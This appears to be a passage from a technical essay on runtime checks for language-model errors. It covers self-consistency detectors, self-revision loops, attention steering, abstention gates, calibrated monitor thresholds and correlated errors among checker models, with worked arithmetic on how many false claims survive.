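Defenders of training-time methods object that no reference for truth exists at runtime, because a system that had the right answer could simply give it. But a check only needs evidence that tends to conflict with the draft when the draft is wrong, just as a thermostat only needs a reasonably good thermometer.

The evidence that is easiest to obtain comes from the model itself. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors that use this evidence, both on errors that the model repeated in all 15 extra samples and on errors where the samples varied. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5.

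| Evidence | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own rating of its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| The model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Its activations plus a second model's | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The researchers trained a small network to recognise wrong answers from the model's activations. For the last row, they also had a second model read the answer and trained another network on that model's activations.

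Agreement among samples could not detect the repeated errors, because the researchers had selected those errors for agreement. The other signals also got worse, though the selection did not guarantee that they would. Larger models made fewer of the errors that vary between samples but about as many of the repeated ones, so sampling more answers may become less useful as models improve. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in larger systems, three extra samples all supported four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. Rephrasing the request for a confidence rating without changing its meaning also moved the ratings of 4–9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

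A second model can help even without outside sources, but more on some tasks than others. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, whereas checking from memory who won a battle takes the same knowledge as answering the question. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found larger gains from checking on logic and mathematics than on factual recall. A second model working from memory therefore helps least with factual errors, which matter most to the open-loop argument.

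When a town elects a new mayor, a current record changes but none of these signals do. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the two kinds of evidence. The researchers randomly assigned one of two values to a hidden record, such as the state of a warehouse dispatch. In ordinary updates, a model saw three earlier reports, which might be out of date or wrong, and chose a value. In verification updates, software read the record and wrote down its value. Because the value was random, the model could not have learned it in training, so if all three reports in an ordinary update were wrong, it had no evidence to correct them.

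Running code also gives evidence about the draft itself. A program that crashes has a fault whatever any model predicts about it.

### Revising a draft

Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, built a loop around GPT-4 that detects and revises errors without outside evidence. Its sensor combines disagreement among five sampled solutions, the model's lowest stated confidence in any step, and the model's check of whether each step follows from the last. A weighted sum of these signals gives an error score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counts as an error.

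One task asked for the total discount when a shop takes 20% off a price and then 15% off the reduced price. GPT-4 first answered 35%. Three of five samples agreed, the model gave the faulty step a confidence of 35 out of 100, and the logic check failed. The error score was

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.64.

After the controller sent feedback that the second discount applies to the reduced price, the model corrected its answer to 32%. The loop runs at most three times. If a revision raises the error score by more than 0.1, the system restores the previous version.

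On 440 reasoning tasks, CyberCorrect raised accuracy from 58.4% to 79.8%. Asking the model to reconsider raised it to 61.2%, and Chain-of-Verification, an earlier method in which the model turns its claims into questions and answers them, raised it to 73.6%. CyberCorrect fixed 78% of arithmetic errors but only 54% of false premises, which fits the open-loop argument because recognising a false premise may take outside facts.

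The loop also changed some right answers to wrong ones. It fixed 68.7% of the answers that were wrong at first, which would have raised accuracy to 87% if it had kept every right answer. Accuracy was 79.8%, so the loop must have spoiled about seven right answers per 100 tasks. By the paper's own measure, harmful revisions occurred in 8.2% of tasks with the loop, compared with 22.7% with simple reconsideration. But this measure counts rises in the detector's error score, and the detector can be wrong.

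A separate model can supply the feedback instead. Developers can train it together with the answering model and run both after deployment, so that it suggests improvements only when a draft is poor. Researchers have used this arrangement to reduce unsafe answers and needless refusals. Because they designed it for safety, a version for factual errors would also need evidence about the facts.

### Steering a draft towards the evidence

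When the evidence is already in the prompt, a controller can act while the model is still writing. *COMPASS* adjusts attention heads, the parts of the network that draw on earlier text. It measures how much of each head's attention goes to the evidence, and a classifier uses recent measurements to estimate the risk of an unsupported claim. When the risk exceeds a target, the controller makes selected heads attend more to the evidence. The size of the adjustment depends on the current risk and on how much excess risk has built up.

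The shift is small. At its maximum setting, the controller would raise an average selected head's attention to the passage from, for example, 40% to about 41.5%. Even so, the share of answers with unsupported content fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points in models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The method doesn't need a second draft, although reading the attention and updating the controller slow the model slightly.

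The setpoint of this loop is agreement with the passage. If the passage comes from last year's website and the mayor has since changed, better control makes the chatbot more likely to name the former mayor.

### Withholding an answer

A gate takes the simplest action and blocks any answer with too little support. The gate in Hintsanen's *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (2026) averages three measures, each between 0 and 1: agreement among three sampled answers, the overlap between answers to the original question and a reworded one, and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45.

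Hintsanen tested the gate on 50 questions, including some that the supplied text could not answer. Without help, GPT-4o answered 30% of the questions when it should have abstained. The gate cut this to 18%. Without the gate, instructing the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut the rate to zero, but the model also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered. The gate alone declined none of those ten. Combining the gate and the instruction gave the same results as the instruction alone.

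The gate did worst when two sources contradicted each other, because it counts matching words as support and doesn't check whether another source disagrees. GPT-4o picked one source's answer and repeated it consistently, and the gate let seven of the ten answers through. Those seven scored at least 0.67 for agreement, 0.46 for overlap and 0.26 for words found in the text. These minimums average 0.463, just above the limit.

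A second test used 100 questions with no supplied text and counted every answer as a failure, even a true one. The gate blocked 98–100% of the answers, which shows that it reliably blocks answers when no text is supplied, but not that it can distinguish true answers from false ones.

### Choosing an alarm threshold

A threshold such as 0.45 means little until someone measures how many correct answers it blocks. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use labelled examples to set the threshold. Their monitor scores an answer step by step as the model writes it and raises an alarm the first time a score falls below the threshold.

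The developer decides what share of right answers the monitor may interrupt. If the share is 10% and the developer has 99 right answers for calibration, the developer picks the highest threshold that interrupts no more than nine of them, because (9 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 10%. The false-alarm rate on new answers will then average at most 10% over possible calibration sets, provided the new answers come from the same distribution. A sudden change in what users ask about can break that guarantee.

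At a given false-alarm limit, the number of errors the monitor catches depends on the signal it uses. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a small Mistral model that solved only 26% of a set of mathematics problems. With the limit near 30%, a monitor using scores from a separate model trained to grade each step caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while one using the Mistral model's own token probabilities caught about half.

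Out of 1,000 solutions by this model, 740 would be wrong. Suppose the system withholds every solution that raises an alarm. With the separate grader as the sensor, 74 of the 256 solutions released would be wrong, or 29%. With the model's own probabilities as the sensor, 370 of 552 would be wrong, or 67%. Both cases use the same threshold rule, so the difference comes entirely from the sensor.

### How many errors get through

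The same arithmetic applies to factual claims. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 100 are false. A checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. If the system withholds every flagged claim, it removes 80 false claims and 45 true ones. This leaves 875 claims, of which 20 (2.3%) are false.

Now suppose the checker misses many of the same errors as the writer and catches only 30% of the false claims. With the same rate of false alarms, 70 of the 925 remaining claims are false, or 7.6%. The error overlap, the share of the writer's errors that the checker accepts, has risen from 20% to 70%.

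In general, if e is the share of false claims, d the share of them that the checker catches and f the share of true claims that it flags, then the error rate after withholding is

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

Revising flagged claims instead of withholding them keeps more of the answer but removes fewer errors. For example, rewriting might correct 60% of the flagged false claims but introduce errors into 20% of the flagged true ones.

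| Checker | False claims after withholding | False claims after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Catches 80% of errors | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 61 of 1,000 (6.1%) |
| Catches 30% of errors | 70 of 925 (7.6%) | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) |

With the weaker checker, rewriting only reduces the number of errors from 100 to 91. The checker misses 70 of the original errors, and the rewrite fails to fix another 12 and adds 9 new ones.

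### Blind spots that models share

Defenders of RLHF can argue that the second case is the realistic one, because language models learn from similar text and make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) supports much of this objection. The study compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate models shared more of their errors. When the researchers used one model to mark another's work, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

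Stronger and newer models can also have highly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then when the first is wrong, the second is also wrong with probability p + ρ(1 − p). With p at 0.08, that probability is about 60%, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

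In the example above, a checker with an error overlap of 60% would leave 60 false claims among 915, or 6.6%. This figure is only a rough guide, because judging pairs of responses differs from checking facts. Some of the overlap may also come from mistakes in the benchmark, since a wrong reference label causes every judge that answers correctly to be scored as wrong.

Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact checking and code review. Repeated votes by one model were usually almost identical. For openly available models from different families, the correlation between the hidden scores behind their votes averaged about 0.6. In a simple version of Li and Hai's statistical model, if judges have that correlation and are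 each right 80% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong about 14% of the time even with infinitely many judges.

Voting can do worse than the best single model. On a Colombian law benchmark, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models also make similar errors when forecasting events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters.

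Other experiments found much less overlap. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated the same error in every sample. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different families solve problems independently and used their agreement to choose among 12 drafts by one of those models. This method chose a right answer on 56.7% of 30 competition mathematics problems, the best possible result with those drafts. Taking the most common answer among the drafts scored 36.7%, and having the model grade its own drafts scored 30%.

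Part of the disagreement comes from the form of the questions. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so two models that are both wrong often choose the same one, while a mathematics problem has unlimited possible wrong answers. Liu found that all four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the competition problems, 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of questions from a broad test with up to ten options. A checker whose wrong answer differs from the writer's can still detect a mismatch, but it can't supply the correct answer.

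The choice of checker therefore matters. Lu and colleagues found that models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own model family than from other families. Among pairs from different families, checking helped less when the two models wrote similar solutions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured similarity by how well software could compress two models' texts together. Across 38 models, the least similar pairs shared about half as many failures beyond what chance would predict as the most similar pairs did.

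A checker has to be capable as well as unusual. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking on difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to identify errors by stronger models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own work. A checker that reads the town's website avoids much of this trade-off. It can look up the new mayor's name instead of relying on what either model remembers, although both models can still misread the page in the same way.

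### False alarms and cost

Like a model's review of its own draft, an outside check can introduce more errors than it fixes, and this risk grows as the model writing the draft becomes more accurate. At the 0.8% error rate of GPT-5.2's thinking version, 1,000 claims contain eight errors. The checker that catches 80% of errors would find about six of them, but with its 5% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 50 true claims. If the system rewrote every flagged claim with the success rates assumed above, it would fix about four errors and introduce about ten.

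Withholding claims avoids the new errors but loses about eight true claims for every false one it removes. That could be worthwhile for drug doses but not for casual questions about history. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, the same checker removes 45 true claims and 80 false ones, so withholding is worthwhile when a false claim does more than 0.56 times as much harm as losing a true one. With the checker that catches only 30% of false claims, that threshold rises to 1.5 times.

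The right threshold therefore depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Majority voting had a loss of 60.25. Li and Hai reduced this to 52.50 by weighting the mistakes by seriousness when choosing how many votes to require, and to 50.77 by also allowing for correlated errors. Most of the improvement came from the weighting, which a developer can set without measuring any correlation.

Checking also takes computation and time. CyberCorrect used an average of 14.7 calls to the model per task, compared with one for an unchecked answer. A lighter version that measured only sample agreement used 7.3 calls and still reached 77.9% accuracy. A system that checks every claim and catches 80% of errors runs about 12 checks per error caught when 10% of claims are false, but about 156 when 0.8% are false. Checking only recent, local or high-stakes claims would reduce the number of checks but miss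 errors in other claims.

Checking before release also makes the user wait. A monitor that runs while the chatbot writes can stop a bad answer early, so the rest doesn't have to be generated. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor raised its correct alarms about halfway through a solution. But if the chatbot displays text as it writes, the user may already have read the error by then.

### Two equally accurate checkers

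Reynolds predicts that, of two equally accurate checkers with the same evidence, the one that shares fewer errors with the model that wrote the draft will correct more errors. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, he proposes testing this by comparing a checker from that model's lineage with one trained and calibrated separately. Both would follow the same rule for revising drafts.

Matching two checkers on accuracy does not isolate the effect of error overlap. On a fixed set of claims, if one of two equally accurate checkers accepts fewer false claims, it must also flag more true ones. Suppose a writer makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and each checker misjudges 90. The first accepts 70 false claims and flags 20 true ones, while the second accepts 20 false claims and flags 70 true ones. Withholding flagged claims leaves an error rate of 7.4% with the first checker and 2.4% with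 the second. But the second also removes 50 more true claims, so its advantage might only mean that it flags claims more readily.

Researchers could avoid this problem by matching the two checkers' accuracy on other writers' claims, then setting each checker's threshold so that both wrongly flag the same share of this writer's true claims. Any remaining difference in errors caught would come from how much each checker's blind spots overlap with the writer's.

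They would also have to measure the overlap in the checkers' errors instead of assuming it from the checkers' origins. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same company (0.40). Lu and colleagues' results come closest to the proposed test and agree with Reynolds's prediction, but their checkers also differed in accuracy, so the effect of independence can't be separated from the effect of accuracy.
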